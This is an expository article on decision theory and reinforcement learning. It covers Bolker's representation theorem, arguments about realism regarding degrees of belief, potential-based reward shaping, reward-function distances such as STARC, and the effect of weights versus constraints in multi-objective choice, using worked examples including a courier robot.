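If one swim in ten leads to cramp, the utility of swimming is 0.1 times the utility of swimming with cramp plus 0.9 times the utility of swimming without it. The agent never has to rank artificial gambles, such as one in which tomorrow's weather depends on a coin toss. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, gives the conditions under which preferences fit this theory and states how far those preferences determine the probabilities P and utilities U.

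They determine less than Savage's do. Even without letting utility vary by state, one can replace P and U with

P′(A) = P(A) × (cU(A) + d)

U′(A) = (aU(A) + b) / (cU(A) + d).

This is a *fractional linear transformation*. The constants must satisfy ad − bc > 0, and cU(A) + d must be positive for every proposition A. When A is certain to be true, cU(A) + d must equal 1, so that the new probabilities still sum to 1.

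Let Q(A) = P(A)U(A), so that utility is the ratio Q/P. The averaging formula implies that Q, like P, adds up over mutually exclusive propositions. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) describe Bolker's axioms as guaranteeing such a ratio of two measures. The transformation replaces Q with aQ + bP and P with cQ + dP. Both still add up, and the new ratio rises whenever the old one does, so every proposition keeps its place in the preference ranking.

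Demski's *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex* uses the example of a traveller who can go left or right. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. The table applies the transformation with a = 1, b = 0, c = −0.5 and d = 1.

| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
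| Left World, goes left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Left World, goes right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Right World, goes left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right World, goes right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |
| Goes left | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.29 |
| Goes right | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5625 | −0.22 |

The traveller goes left under either description, but the new one makes good outcomes less likely and, to compensate, better. In the original description, the path taken is no evidence of which world the traveller is in. In the new one, the chance of being in Left World is 29% if the traveller goes left and 67% if the traveller goes right.

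The transformation doesn't even preserve the ratios between gaps in utility. The gap between the city and the village was half the gap between the village and the swamp, and now it is larger. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, preferences among gambles with every possible probability fix those ratios, but here the agent ranks only propositions with the probabilities it already gives them.

If utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, the probabilities are unique. Any nonzero c would make cU(A) + d negative for some proposition, so c must be 0. Then P′ = P, and U′ can differ from U only by a positive affine transformation. If utilities are limited on just one side, c can still differ from 0, but only in one direction. The traveller's utilities run from −1 to 1, so c can be anything strictly between −1 and 1. An objective with a highest and a lowest possible score always leaves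 some freedom in the choice of c.

One could also rule out the strange probabilities directly. A reader of Demski's post objected that someone who thinks both worlds are equally likely, whichever path they take, can't adopt those probabilities. In this example, requiring the path to carry no information about the world forces c to be 0. But that requirement is a claim about the agent's beliefs, and the agent could have the same preferences even if it were false. Demski thinks that axioms designed to exclude the transformation, such as Savage's, are "cheating".

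### Whether one description is the true one

One might think that an agent who satisfies the axioms must really have the probabilities that the theorem assigns to it. Philosophers have used this idea to argue that rational beliefs obey the laws of probability:

1. A rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, with a unique probability function.
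3. If an agent can be represented in this way, the functions describe its actual beliefs and desires.
4. Therefore, a rational agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

The second premise is a theorem if "unique" has Savage's restricted meaning. Much of the dispute is over the third. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, shows that the same preferences fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. His example replaces p with b = 9p + 1. A certain event then gets 10, an impossible one gets 1, and the degree for "A or B" is no longer the sum of the degrees for A and B when the two exclude each other. An act's value is now the sum of b(E)u − u over events instead of the sum of p(E)u. In the insurance example, an event with a probability of 0.5 gets a degree of 5.5, and partial cover is worth (5.5 × 5 − 5) + (5.5 × 9 − 9) =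 63, nine times its old value of 7. Every other contract's value is also multiplied by nine, so the choices don't change.

Zynda sees three ways to keep the argument. One can treat degrees of belief as just a way of describing preferences. One can hold that only comparative beliefs, such as "rain is more likely than snow", are real. Or one can argue on other grounds, such as simplicity, that the probabilistic description is the true one.

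Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reject the third premise even for agents who satisfy every axiom. Suppose Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. The theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

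Such a mind would be impossible if expected utility always tied beliefs and desires to preferences. Meacham and Weisberg consider three readings of the claim that it does. If the claim is about real people, there is plenty of evidence against it. For example, many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. If it is only about people who satisfy all the axioms, there is little evidence either way, because no one is known to satisfy them all. If it is true because "belief" and "utility" are defined as whatever the theorem assigns, then telling people to maximise expected utility is empty advice, because anyone who has beliefs and utilities in this sense already does.

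They also reject the view that only comparisons of likelihood are real. People take longer to decide which of two almost equally unlikely events to bet on than to choose between a certainty and an absurdity. How long people take seems to depend on how far apart their degrees of belief are.

*Constructivists* regard preferences as fundamental and probabilities as a way of summarising them. If more than one probability function fits an agent's preferences, they think nothing real is lost, because there was never a fact about which belief function the agent had. This view is consistent, but it has to account for the two insurance buyers who react differently to the same expert. A constructivist can say that the buyers' preferences do differ, since they would make different choices after hearing the expert's estimate. Any difference between "beliefs" and "values" then lies in this wider set of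 possible choices, which an observer of ordinary purchases doesn't see.

*Realists* think that beliefs exist independently of preferences and help to cause them. They therefore need to distinguish a change in notation from a change in the agent's mental state. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proposes a test. Two descriptions mean the same if each belief number in one can be translated into a belief number in the other, and each utility number into a utility number, with the two translations done separately and the link to preferences preserved. The table applies this test to five alternatives to p.

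| Replacement for p | What compensates for it | Same psychology? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10p | Nothing needed | Yes |
| 9p + 1 | Subtracting u for each event | Yes |
| 10 to the power p | Multiplying powers instead of adding products | Yes |
| p distorted, with its order kept | An attitude to risk that undoes the distortion | No |
| Any q that is positive where p is | Utilities rescaled in each state | No |

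Zynda's example therefore only changes the notation, like switching from adding lengths to multiplying them. Rescaling utilities by state changes more than the notation. In the insurance example, it turns a utility of 5 into 3.125 if the buyer is injured and 12.5 if the buyer is healthy, and no rule for translating utilities can turn 5 into both. The case of distorted probabilities is less clear. One could read the distorted beliefs and the attitude to risk as two components of what p represented as a single thing, but the new description would still be more specific than the old one.

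If this test is right, a realist can dismiss Zynda's example but must still take state-dependent utility seriously. There is then a fact about whether the buyer overestimates the risk or cares less about money after an injury, but we can't tell which from the purchases.

### Agents that do not maximise expected utility

Baccelli's 2019 paper and Mononen's work show that choices can separate beliefs from values in some models of choice under uncertainty, and that they can sometimes reveal beliefs even when the agent cannot influence which state comes about. Until recently, the usual view was that neither was possible.

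An extremely cautious buyer who has no idea how likely an injury is judges each contract by its worst case. With the original utilities, the worst cases are 0 for no cover, 5 for partial and 3 for full, so the buyer takes partial cover. If the utilities in the two states are instead 0.625u and 2.5u, the worst cases are 0, 3.1 and 5.6, and the buyer takes full cover. The buyer already considers every probability from 0 to 1, so no change of belief can cancel this change in values. If such a buyer can choose any amount of cover, they insure until they are equally well off in both states, so their purchase shows which outcomes in the two states they value equally.

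The method also works for less extreme caution. Suppose the buyer thinks the chance of injury is between 40% and 60% and judges contracts by the lowest expected utility in that range. If a contract leaves the buyer worse off when injured, the worst case is a 60% chance of injury, and the buyer would give up to 1.5 units of utility when healthy for one more unit when injured. If the contract leaves the buyer worse off when healthy, the worst case is 40%, and the buyer would give up only 0.67 units at most. The rate changes where the two states are equally good. An expected utility maximiser has the same rate throughout, so the method has no such change to detect.

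Mononen proves a general version for a broad class of models that includes this one. Roughly, choices identify the probabilities if and only if the agent is unsure about the relative likelihood of every pair of states. In many of these models, choices also identify the utilities. In the rest, they show only how differences in utility compare across states, not the utility levels. Mononen therefore calls the failure under expected utility a "knife-edge case".

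Baccelli reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Many models outside expected utility behave as if the agent used different probabilities for different acts, like the 40% and 60% above. To hide a change in beliefs, the rescaling of utilities would usually have to differ between acts too. If utility can't depend on the act in this way, choices determine the beliefs whenever the agent's probabilities vary enough. With n states, n linearly independent sets of probabilities are enough. But Baccelli notes that choices can't test this restriction on utility. If the agent's values could vary with both the state and the act, the original problem would return for each act separately.

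Baccelli warns that a set of probabilities inferred from choices can combine the agent's beliefs with its attitude to uncertainty, so even a unique set may not describe beliefs alone. For example, the buyer with a range of 40% to 60% makes the same choices as one with a range of 30% to 70% who gives the worst case three-quarters of the weight and the best case one quarter. The answer in Mononen's theorem is unique because it is the smallest set of probabilities that fits the choices, which is 40% to 60% for both buyers.

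## Rewards that cancel over time

In the insurance example, a change in the buyer's beliefs cancelled a change in the buyer's values. Rewards can also cancel each other if the agent gains reward at one step and loses an equivalent amount at a later one.

An agent that earns nothing until it reaches its goal may take a very long time to find it, so designers often add rewards for making progress. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can go badly wrong. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their account of the first experiments, in which they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

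The courier can fail in the same way. Suppose its designer adds a bonus of 4.5 for every arrival at the workshop. Delivering by way of the workshop is now worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 12 = 15.3. But circling between the depot and the workshop without ever delivering earns 4.5 on every second step, which is worth 4.5 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 23.7. A robot that maximises discounted reward will therefore circle forever.

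Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. This is *potential shaping*. They proved that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any choice of Φ and any transition dynamics.

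### Why the extra rewards cancel

Take an endless course of action through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, so the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). The agent's choices don't affect where it starts, so every policy's expected return from s₀ changes by the same amount and the policies keep their ranking.

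To apply this to the courier, let Φ(workshop) = 5 and let Φ be 0 everywhere else. Going to the workshop now gives a reward of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, as the bonus did, but leaving it subtracts 5. Delivering from the workshop therefore gives 7 and turning back gives −5. The workshop route is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 10.8, and a full circle is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.

Potential shaping takes its name from physics. The work gravity does on a hiker depends only on the heights at which the hike starts and ends, and potential shaping has the same property. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) develop the analogy in *Calculus on MDPs* and prove a converse, that a bounded reward is potential shaping if its total over an endless course of action depends only on the starting state.

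The argument works from any starting state, so shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same Φ(s). The differences between action values don't change, and a Boltzmann chooser behaves as before. Klassen points out that the same shift applies to the value of every policy, including bad ones. A policy that falls 0.3 short of the best under the shaped rewards also falls 0.3 short under the original ones, so a nearly optimal policy learned from shaped rewards is also nearly optimal for the original task.

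*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends the result to several agents that influence each other. It proves that potential shaping preserves every Nash equilibrium (a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own), even if each agent has a different potential.

### What the necessity claim covers

Ng and colleagues also proved that potential shaping is *necessary*, but other extra rewards can still leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. For example, raising the courier's direct payment from 10 to 10.7 isn't potential shaping, yet it doesn't change the best policy. The same is true of a bonus for arriving at the workshop, as long as the bonus stays below about 2.53.

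A designer may add a bonus F to the rewards without knowing the transition dynamics or the other rewards. If F isn't potential shaping, adding it changes the optimal policy for some dynamics and rewards. This claim covers only additions, since multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

Lu and colleagues write out a proof modelled on the original one, and it needs only three states. Call them the depot, the workshop and the end, and suppose that nothing happens after the end. Compare the total bonus for going through the workshop with the bonus for going directly:

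Δ = F(depot, workshop) + γF(workshop, end) − F(depot, end).

Suppose Δ is positive and these two routes are the only options in an environment that gives a reward of Δ/2 for the direct route and none for the other. Without F, the direct route is better by Δ/2. F adds Δ more to the workshop route than to the direct one, so with F the workshop route is better by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the same rewards produce the opposite reversal. So F is safe only if Δ = 0 for every pair of states used as depot and workshop. In that case F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ(s) = −F(s, end), which is potential shaping.

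For the bonus of 4.5 on arriving at the workshop, Δ = 4.5. If the rewards without the bonus are 2.25 for the direct route and 0 for the workshop route, the bonus makes the robot choose the workshop route. The robot can't circle in this environment, so a bonus can go wrong even without circling.

This proof assumes the designer knows so little about the dynamics that any state might lead to any other. Designers usually know more. Someone building an agent for a maze may not know where the walls are but does know that the agent can't jump between opposite corners. Jenner and colleagues show that such knowledge doesn't usually help. Even if the designer can rule out many steps, only potential shaping is safe, provided that wherever two different next states are possible, the agent might have a different action leading to each.

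### Tasks that end

If the task ends after N steps in state s_N, the telescoping sum leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on what the agent did. This term vanishes only if the task goes on forever. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states, whose rewards are 0 and 100 and whose potentials are 1,000 and 10. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a starting potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent goes to the wrong state.

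The remedy is to set Φ to zero wherever a run stops. Setting the extra reward for the last step to zero, as Grześ had suggested earlier, isn't enough, because misleading potentials in the states just before the end would then have the same effect. Φ must also be zero when a run stops because time is up. Suppose Φ(workshop) = 12 and each trial lasts one step. Going to the workshop then has a shaped reward of 10.8, more than the 10 for delivering, although its original reward is zero. Grześ shows that one can treat the workshop's potential as zero in runs that stop there and keep its usual value in runs that continue.

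The same condition explains when adding a constant c to the reward of every step makes a difference. In an endless task, the constant adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to every course of action, so it does not change how they rank. This is potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. But if a task can end, that potential is not zero at the end. A course of action that ends after n steps gains c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which depends on n.

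The table shows what happens to the courier.

| Constant added | Deliver at once | Deliver via workshop | Circle for ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 10.8 | 0 |
| −1 per step | 9 | 8.9 | −10 |
| +2 per step | 12 | 14.6 | 20 |
| +2 per step, continuing after delivery | 30 | 30.8 | 20 |

As before, a penalty of 1 per step makes the robot deliver at once, and a bonus of 2 per step makes it circle forever. Constants between a penalty of about 0.89 and a bonus of about 1.33 don't change the best policy. In the last row, the robot keeps receiving 2 per step after it delivers. All three courses of action therefore gain 20, and the bonus doesn't affect which is best.

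A potential of −20 at the depot and the workshop and 0 at the end gives exactly the same numbers. Every step before the last then adds 2 to the reward, and the last step adds 20. That 20 consists of 2 for the step itself and 18 for the bonuses that the robot gives up by finishing.

### The inert part of a reward function

Potential shaping has a geometric meaning. An agent's expected return is a sum over all possible steps. Each step contributes its reward multiplied by how often the agent is expected to take it, with later occasions discounted. The table gives these discounted frequencies for the courier, starting from the depot.

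| Policy | Depot: deliver | Depot: go to workshop | Workshop: deliver | Workshop: return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliver at once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver via workshop | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Circle for ever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

Multiplying the second row by the rewards 10, 0, 12 and 0 and adding the products gives 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. The frequencies depend on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards, and the rewards affect the return only through this sum. Skalse and Abate use this separation throughout their proofs.

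We can treat the four rewards as an arrow in a four-dimensional space, and each row of frequencies as a point in that space. A change to the rewards leaves the ranking of policies alone if it adds the same amount to every policy's return, which means the change is perpendicular to the difference between any two rows. The shaping with Φ(workshop) = 5 changes the four rewards by 0, 4.5, −5 and −5. Multiplying these changes by the frequencies in each row and adding the results gives 0, 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 and 23.7 − 23.7 = 0, so no policy's return changes.

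The frequencies of every policy the courier could follow, including those that choose at random, are a weighted average of these three rows. They therefore fill a triangle, which has only two dimensions. The other two dimensions of the reward space are inert and correspond to the potentials that the designer is free to choose at the depot and the workshop.

Another kind of inert change is possible when an action can have several outcomes. Suppose one in ten attempts to reach the workshop leaves the robot at the depot. If the designer adds 1 for each success and subtracts 9 for each failure, the expected reward for an attempt stays the same, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. Moving reward between an action's possible next states in this way is called *S'-redistribution*. The term also covers any change to the reward for a step that never happens.

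S'-redistribution is more fragile than potential shaping. It makes the robot's returns more variable, so it can be decisive for an agent that cares about risk, and it depends on the exact probabilities. (Both kinds of change can become decisive in a new setting, as discussed in "What behaviour reveals about a reward function, and whether it holds in a new environment".)

### Sharing a ranking and sharing a best policy

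Skalse and Abate prove that potential shaping and S'-redistribution account for every direction in which a reward function can change without affecting how it ranks policies. Once these directions are removed, the ranking depends only on the direction of the remaining reward vector, not on its length. This explains their theorem that two reward functions rank policies identically exactly when they differ only by these two changes and a positive scaling factor.

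Two reward functions that share only their optimal policies can differ much more. By a second theorem of theirs, R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies exactly when there is some function ψ of states such that, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R₁. The expectation is over the next state S′. In effect, one can choose any new values ψ for the states, give the optimal actions exactly the rewards that produce those values, and give the other actions any rewards that leave them worse.

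For example, let ψ be 90 at the depot, 100 at the workshop and 0 at the end. The reward must then be 0 for going to the workshop and 100 for delivering from there. It can be anything below 90 for delivering from the depot and anything below 19 for turning back. If these last two rewards are −1,000 and 18, the robot's best policy stays the same. But circling forever is now worth about 85, close to the maximum of 90, and delivering immediately is worth −1,000. Under the original rewards, they were worth 0 and 10. A training algorithm that stopped a little short of the optimum could therefore produce a robot that never delivers.

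A designer who wants to add something to a reward function without changing the optimal policies can therefore do more, the more they know.

| What the designer knows | Additions that are always safe |
| --- | --- |
| Neither the dynamics nor the other rewards | Potential shaping |
| Which steps are impossible, under the condition of Jenner and colleagues | Potential shaping |
| The dynamics, but not the other rewards | Potential shaping and S'-redistribution |
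| The dynamics and the other rewards | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |

The third row follows from the theorem on policy orderings. If an addition is safe whatever the other rewards are, it must be safe when they are all zero. Every policy is optimal in that case, so all policies must remain optimal when the addition is the only reward. MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) notes that a reward made up only of potential shaping has this property. By the theorem, the only other additions that have it are S'-redistribution and combinations of the two.

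### Measuring the difference that is left

People who infer a reward function from data need to know how far it is from the true one, but much of the numerical difference may have no effect on behaviour. In *STARC* (short for "standardised reward comparison"), Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) propose a family of distances that remove this part of the difference first. The calculation has three steps.

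First, choose any fixed policy π and let V(s) be its expected return from state s under the rewards in question. Replace the reward for taking action a in state s by

E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s).

This is potential shaping with V as the potential, followed by averaging over the next states. The result is the action's *advantage*, which is how much better it is to take a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Two reward functions that differ only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution give the same result. The second step divides the result by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares), so that multiplying all rewards by a constant makes no difference. The third step takes half the straight-line distance between the two standardised reward functions.

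For the courier, let π be the policy of delivering via the workshop. The advantage is then 0 for going to the workshop and for delivering from there. It is 10 − 10.8 = −0.8 for delivering at once and 0.9 × 10.8 − 12 = −2.28 for turning back. The next table compares the original rewards with several altered versions. The last column shows how much of the possible original return of 10.8 a robot loses if it maximises the altered rewards.

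| Change to the rewards | Plain distance | Advantage: deliver at once, turn back | STARC distance | Return lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shaping with Φ(workshop) = 5 | 8.4 | −0.8, −2.28 | 0 | 0 |
| All rewards times 10 | 140.6 | −8, −22.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct payment raised to 10.7 | 0.7 | −0.1, −2.28 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Direct payment raised to 10.9 | 0.9 | 0.1, −2.28 | 0.19 | 0.8 |
| Step cost of 1 | 2 | 0.1, −3.99 | 0.18 | 0.8 |
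| Bonus of 4.5 for reaching workshop | 4.5 | −5.3, 1.77 | 0.70 | 10.8 |

The harmless shaping is further from the original than the disastrous bonus under the plain distance. The STARC distance orders the changes more sensibly, but it gives similar values for raising the direct payment to 10.7 and to 10.9, even though only the larger raise changes what an exact maximiser does. It measures how much harm a change could do to an agent at any stage of optimisation. For instance, with a direct payment of 10.7, the careless robot described earlier would improve its score by switching to direct delivery but lose 0.58 under the original rewards.

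Skalse and Abate give the guarantee in these terms. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under the two reward functions. There is a constant U such that, whenever J₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the *regret*, which is the return under R₁ that an agent loses when optimising R₂ moves it from π₁ to π₂. So a small distance guarantees a small regret, relative to the range of possible returns. A lower bound of the same form also holds, with another positive constant L. For any two reward functions, some pair of policies that J₂ ranks in this way has a regret of at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂), so a large distance means that optimising R₂ can cause a large regret, relative to the same range. Any other distance with both properties agrees with this one up to constant factors. This distance is zero exactly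 when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

The scale runs from 0, for the same ranking, to 1, for the opposite ranking. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives perpendicular reward functions a distance of about 0.5 and notes that almost all pairs are close to perpendicular. But half the straight-line distance between perpendicular arrows of length 1 is about 0.71, so two unrelated reward functions should be about 0.71 apart. A value of 0.5 would be right if the distance were based on the angle between them. Judged against 0.71, the bonus for reaching the workshop leaves almost no relation between the courier's new rewards and its original ones.

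These guarantees require knowing the transition dynamics, and the distance applies only to an environment with those dynamics. An earlier measure, EPIC, avoids this by ignoring the dynamics and removing only potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives neither of the two bounds. Jenner and colleagues add that it includes rewards for steps that can't happen, which can make two reward functions look much further apart than they are.

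Removing the inert part of a reward also helps in training. Some methods guard against mistakes in a reward function by training the agent against an adversary, which picks the worst reward function from a plausible set. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a set contains many versions of the same objective. Because the adversary works from noisy estimates, it can drift unproductively between versions that differ only by potential shaping. Keeping one version of each objective led to higher returns and faster training than existing methods in all the paper's test environments.

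The potential also had to be zero in the starting state. Shaping ordinarily shifts all returns by −Φ(s₀), which doesn't change how policies rank under a single reward function. But an adversary choosing the reward function with the lowest return could pick one merely because of this shift, which could change which policy does best in the worst case.

### The same optimum by a different path

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows exactly how potential shaping affects *Q-learning*, a standard training algorithm. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s. After action a takes the agent from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) a fraction of the way towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

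Wiewiora compares two learners. The first receives shaping rewards and starts with the estimates Q₀(s, a). The second receives no shaping rewards but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Wiewiora proves that if both have the same experiences, they always change their estimates by the same amounts. If their updates have matched so far, the second learner's estimates are still higher than the first's by exactly Φ(s). At the next update, the shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's target. The second learner's target instead includes an extra γΦ(s′), because its estimates for s′ are higher by Φ(s′), but its estimate for s is also higher by Φ(s). The gap between target and estimate is therefore the same for both learners, and so is the update.

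In any state, the second learner's estimates are all higher than the first's by the same amount. If the learners choose actions by comparing their estimates, as almost all learners do, they choose each action with the same probability. When the estimates are stored in a table, changing the initial estimates can therefore reproduce any effect of potential shaping.

But the starting guesses can matter a lot. Suppose the courier always takes the action with the highest estimate, and all its estimates start at 0. If it happens to deliver directly on its first trip, that estimate rises above 0 while the estimate for going to the workshop stays at 0. The courier delivers directly from then on and never discovers the better route.

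If we add shaping with a potential of 20 at both places and 0 at the end, the first direct delivery gives a reward of 10 − 20 = −10, so its estimate falls below 0 and the robot tries the workshop next. The workshop route has a shaped value of 10.8 − 20 = −9.2, and its estimate starts above that and never falls below it. The estimate for direct delivery falls towards −10 each time the robot tries it, so the robot ends up using the workshop route.

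With a potential of −20 instead, every step gives a positive reward, and the robot keeps repeating the first action it tries in each place. If it goes to the workshop and then turns back, it will circle forever. An exact maximiser would be unaffected, because the 20 it would get for finishing makes up for the bonuses it would lose by stopping. But this robot never finishes, so it never learns about the 20.

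Most learners sometimes explore at random, so a bad potential delays them but doesn't trap them permanently. The delay can still be very long. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent must reach a goal. In these tasks, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting estimates are too low. The time grows only polynomially if the estimates start too high and actions have predictable results.

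The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. For the courier this is 10.8 at the depot and 12 at the workshop, which turns the rewards into the advantages −0.8, 0, 0 and −2.28. The best action in each place then has the highest immediate reward, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would act optimally. Designers who still need to train the agent don't know these values, so they have to guess them, for instance from the distance to the goal. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current estimates of these values as the potential and updates them as the agent learns.

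## Extra terms, weights and constraints

Potential shaping never changes which policy is best, whatever its weight. Most other extra terms favour some options over others, so their effect on the agent's choice depends on their weight.

Suppose an agent has three options, each with a score for speed and a score for safety, and picks the one with the highest speed + w × safety.

| Option | Speed | Safety | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 0.75 | Total, w = 1 |
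| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 2 | 11 | 11.5 | 12 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 10 | 11.5 | 13 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 9.5 | 10.25 | 11 |

B is 3 points slower than A but 4 points safer, so the agent chooses A when w is below 0.75 and B when w is above it. In general, if the current choice leads a rival by d on the old terms and trails it by e on the new one, the rival overtakes it once w exceeds d/e. If the current choice also leads on the new term, no positive weight will put the rival ahead.

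A designer who doesn't know which option is safest can still find weights that are too small to matter. A leads by at least 2 on speed, and the safety scores differ by at most 4, so no safety weight below 2/4 = 0.5 can change the choice.

The threshold also depends on the scale used for safety. If the designer scores safety out of 100 instead of 10, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.075. A weight of 0.1 then selects B, although it selected A on the old scale.

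### Options that no weighted sum selects

No weight gives C the highest total, although neither A nor B beats it on both counts. C beats A only if w is above 2, and it beats B only if w is below 1/3. Averaging A and B also shows this. The average has a speed of 8.5 and a safety of 4, both better than C's, so its total is higher for every positive w. The better of A and B scores at least as much as their average, so C can't come first.

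An option is *nondominated* if no other option is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. *ParetoChat* (2026) gives the standard terms, calling a nondominated option *supported* if some weighted sum selects it, like A and B, and *unsupported* if none does, like C.

Most nondominated options can be unsupported. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained agents to steer a submarine towards treasure, where more distant treasures are worth more but each step carries a penalty of 1. The task has ten nondominated solutions, but agents trained with 11 pairs of weights on treasure and time found only the two extreme solutions.

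The problem is caused by adding the scores, and other ways of using weights can select C. The *Chebyshev* rule, in its simplest form, sets the best available score for each objective as a target, here 10 for speed and 6 for safety. It then picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from its target is smallest. With a weight of 1 on speed and 0.9 on safety, the largest shortfalls are 3.6 for A, 3 for B and 2.7 for C, so the rule picks C. In the submarine task, this rule found three solutions, while an algorithm that keeps a set of trade-offs instead of combining the scores found nine.

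C is less attractive if the agent can choose at random. Tossing a coin between A and B does better than C on both objectives, with averages of 8.5 and 4. Similarly, one of the submarine solutions that the weighted sums missed collects treasure worth 1.96 with a time penalty of 4.1, after discounting. A submarine that chose at random between the two extreme solutions, taking the long trip about 5% of the time, would collect the same amount on average with a time penalty of about 1.4.

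*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that weights can recover every nondominated trade-off if policies can randomise. But a weight that makes a mixture optimal also makes other policies equally good. For example, at w = 0.75, A, B and every mixture of the two score 11.5.

### What a constraint can do

Now let w = 0, so that the agent maximises speed, and require a minimum level of safety.

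| Required safety | Options left | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 or less | A, B, C | A |
| Above 2, up to 3 | B, C | C |
| Above 3, up to 6 | B | B |
| Above 6 | None | None |

Requiring a safety of at least 2 does not change the choice, while requiring at least 3 selects C, which no weight could do. The stricter constraint also changes the effect of the weight. With A excluded, the choice switches from C to B at w = 1/3, so a weight of 0.5 now selects B instead of A.

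Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward function can rank policies in the same way as an objective built from several rewards only if that objective amounts to a weighted sum of them. They apply this result to an agent that maximises one return as long as another reaches a threshold, and otherwise tries to raise the second return. No single reward function reproduces this agent's ranking unless the two rewards already rank policies identically, every policy meets the threshold, or no policy exceeds it.

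The constraint doesn't affect the agent's behaviour if every policy meets the threshold, and the main reward doesn't affect it if no policy does. With a required safety of 7, the agent picks B whatever the speeds are.

The theorem concerns the whole ranking of policies, not only which one is best. Skalse and Abate show that any deterministic policy whose actions depend only on the current state is optimal under some reward function. A designer who already knew that C was the right choice could therefore reward choosing C. The constraint selects C even if the designer doesn't know in advance that it is the right choice.

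The agent's behaviour also depends on whether the constraint applies to each choice or to the average. If the average safety has to be at least 3, the agent can pick A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. Its average speed is then 9.25, above C's 8, but three-quarters of its choices have a safety of only 2.

A weight of 0.75 makes the mixture optimal, but it can't replace this average constraint. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that other policies are optimal at the same weight, including some that break the constraint. Here, always picking A scores just as well as the mixture. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the mistake of replacing a constraint with a weight the "scalarization fallacy". It notes an exception for thresholds close to the highest or lowest achievable value, where one of the rewards dominates.

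### Slack constraints and shadow prices

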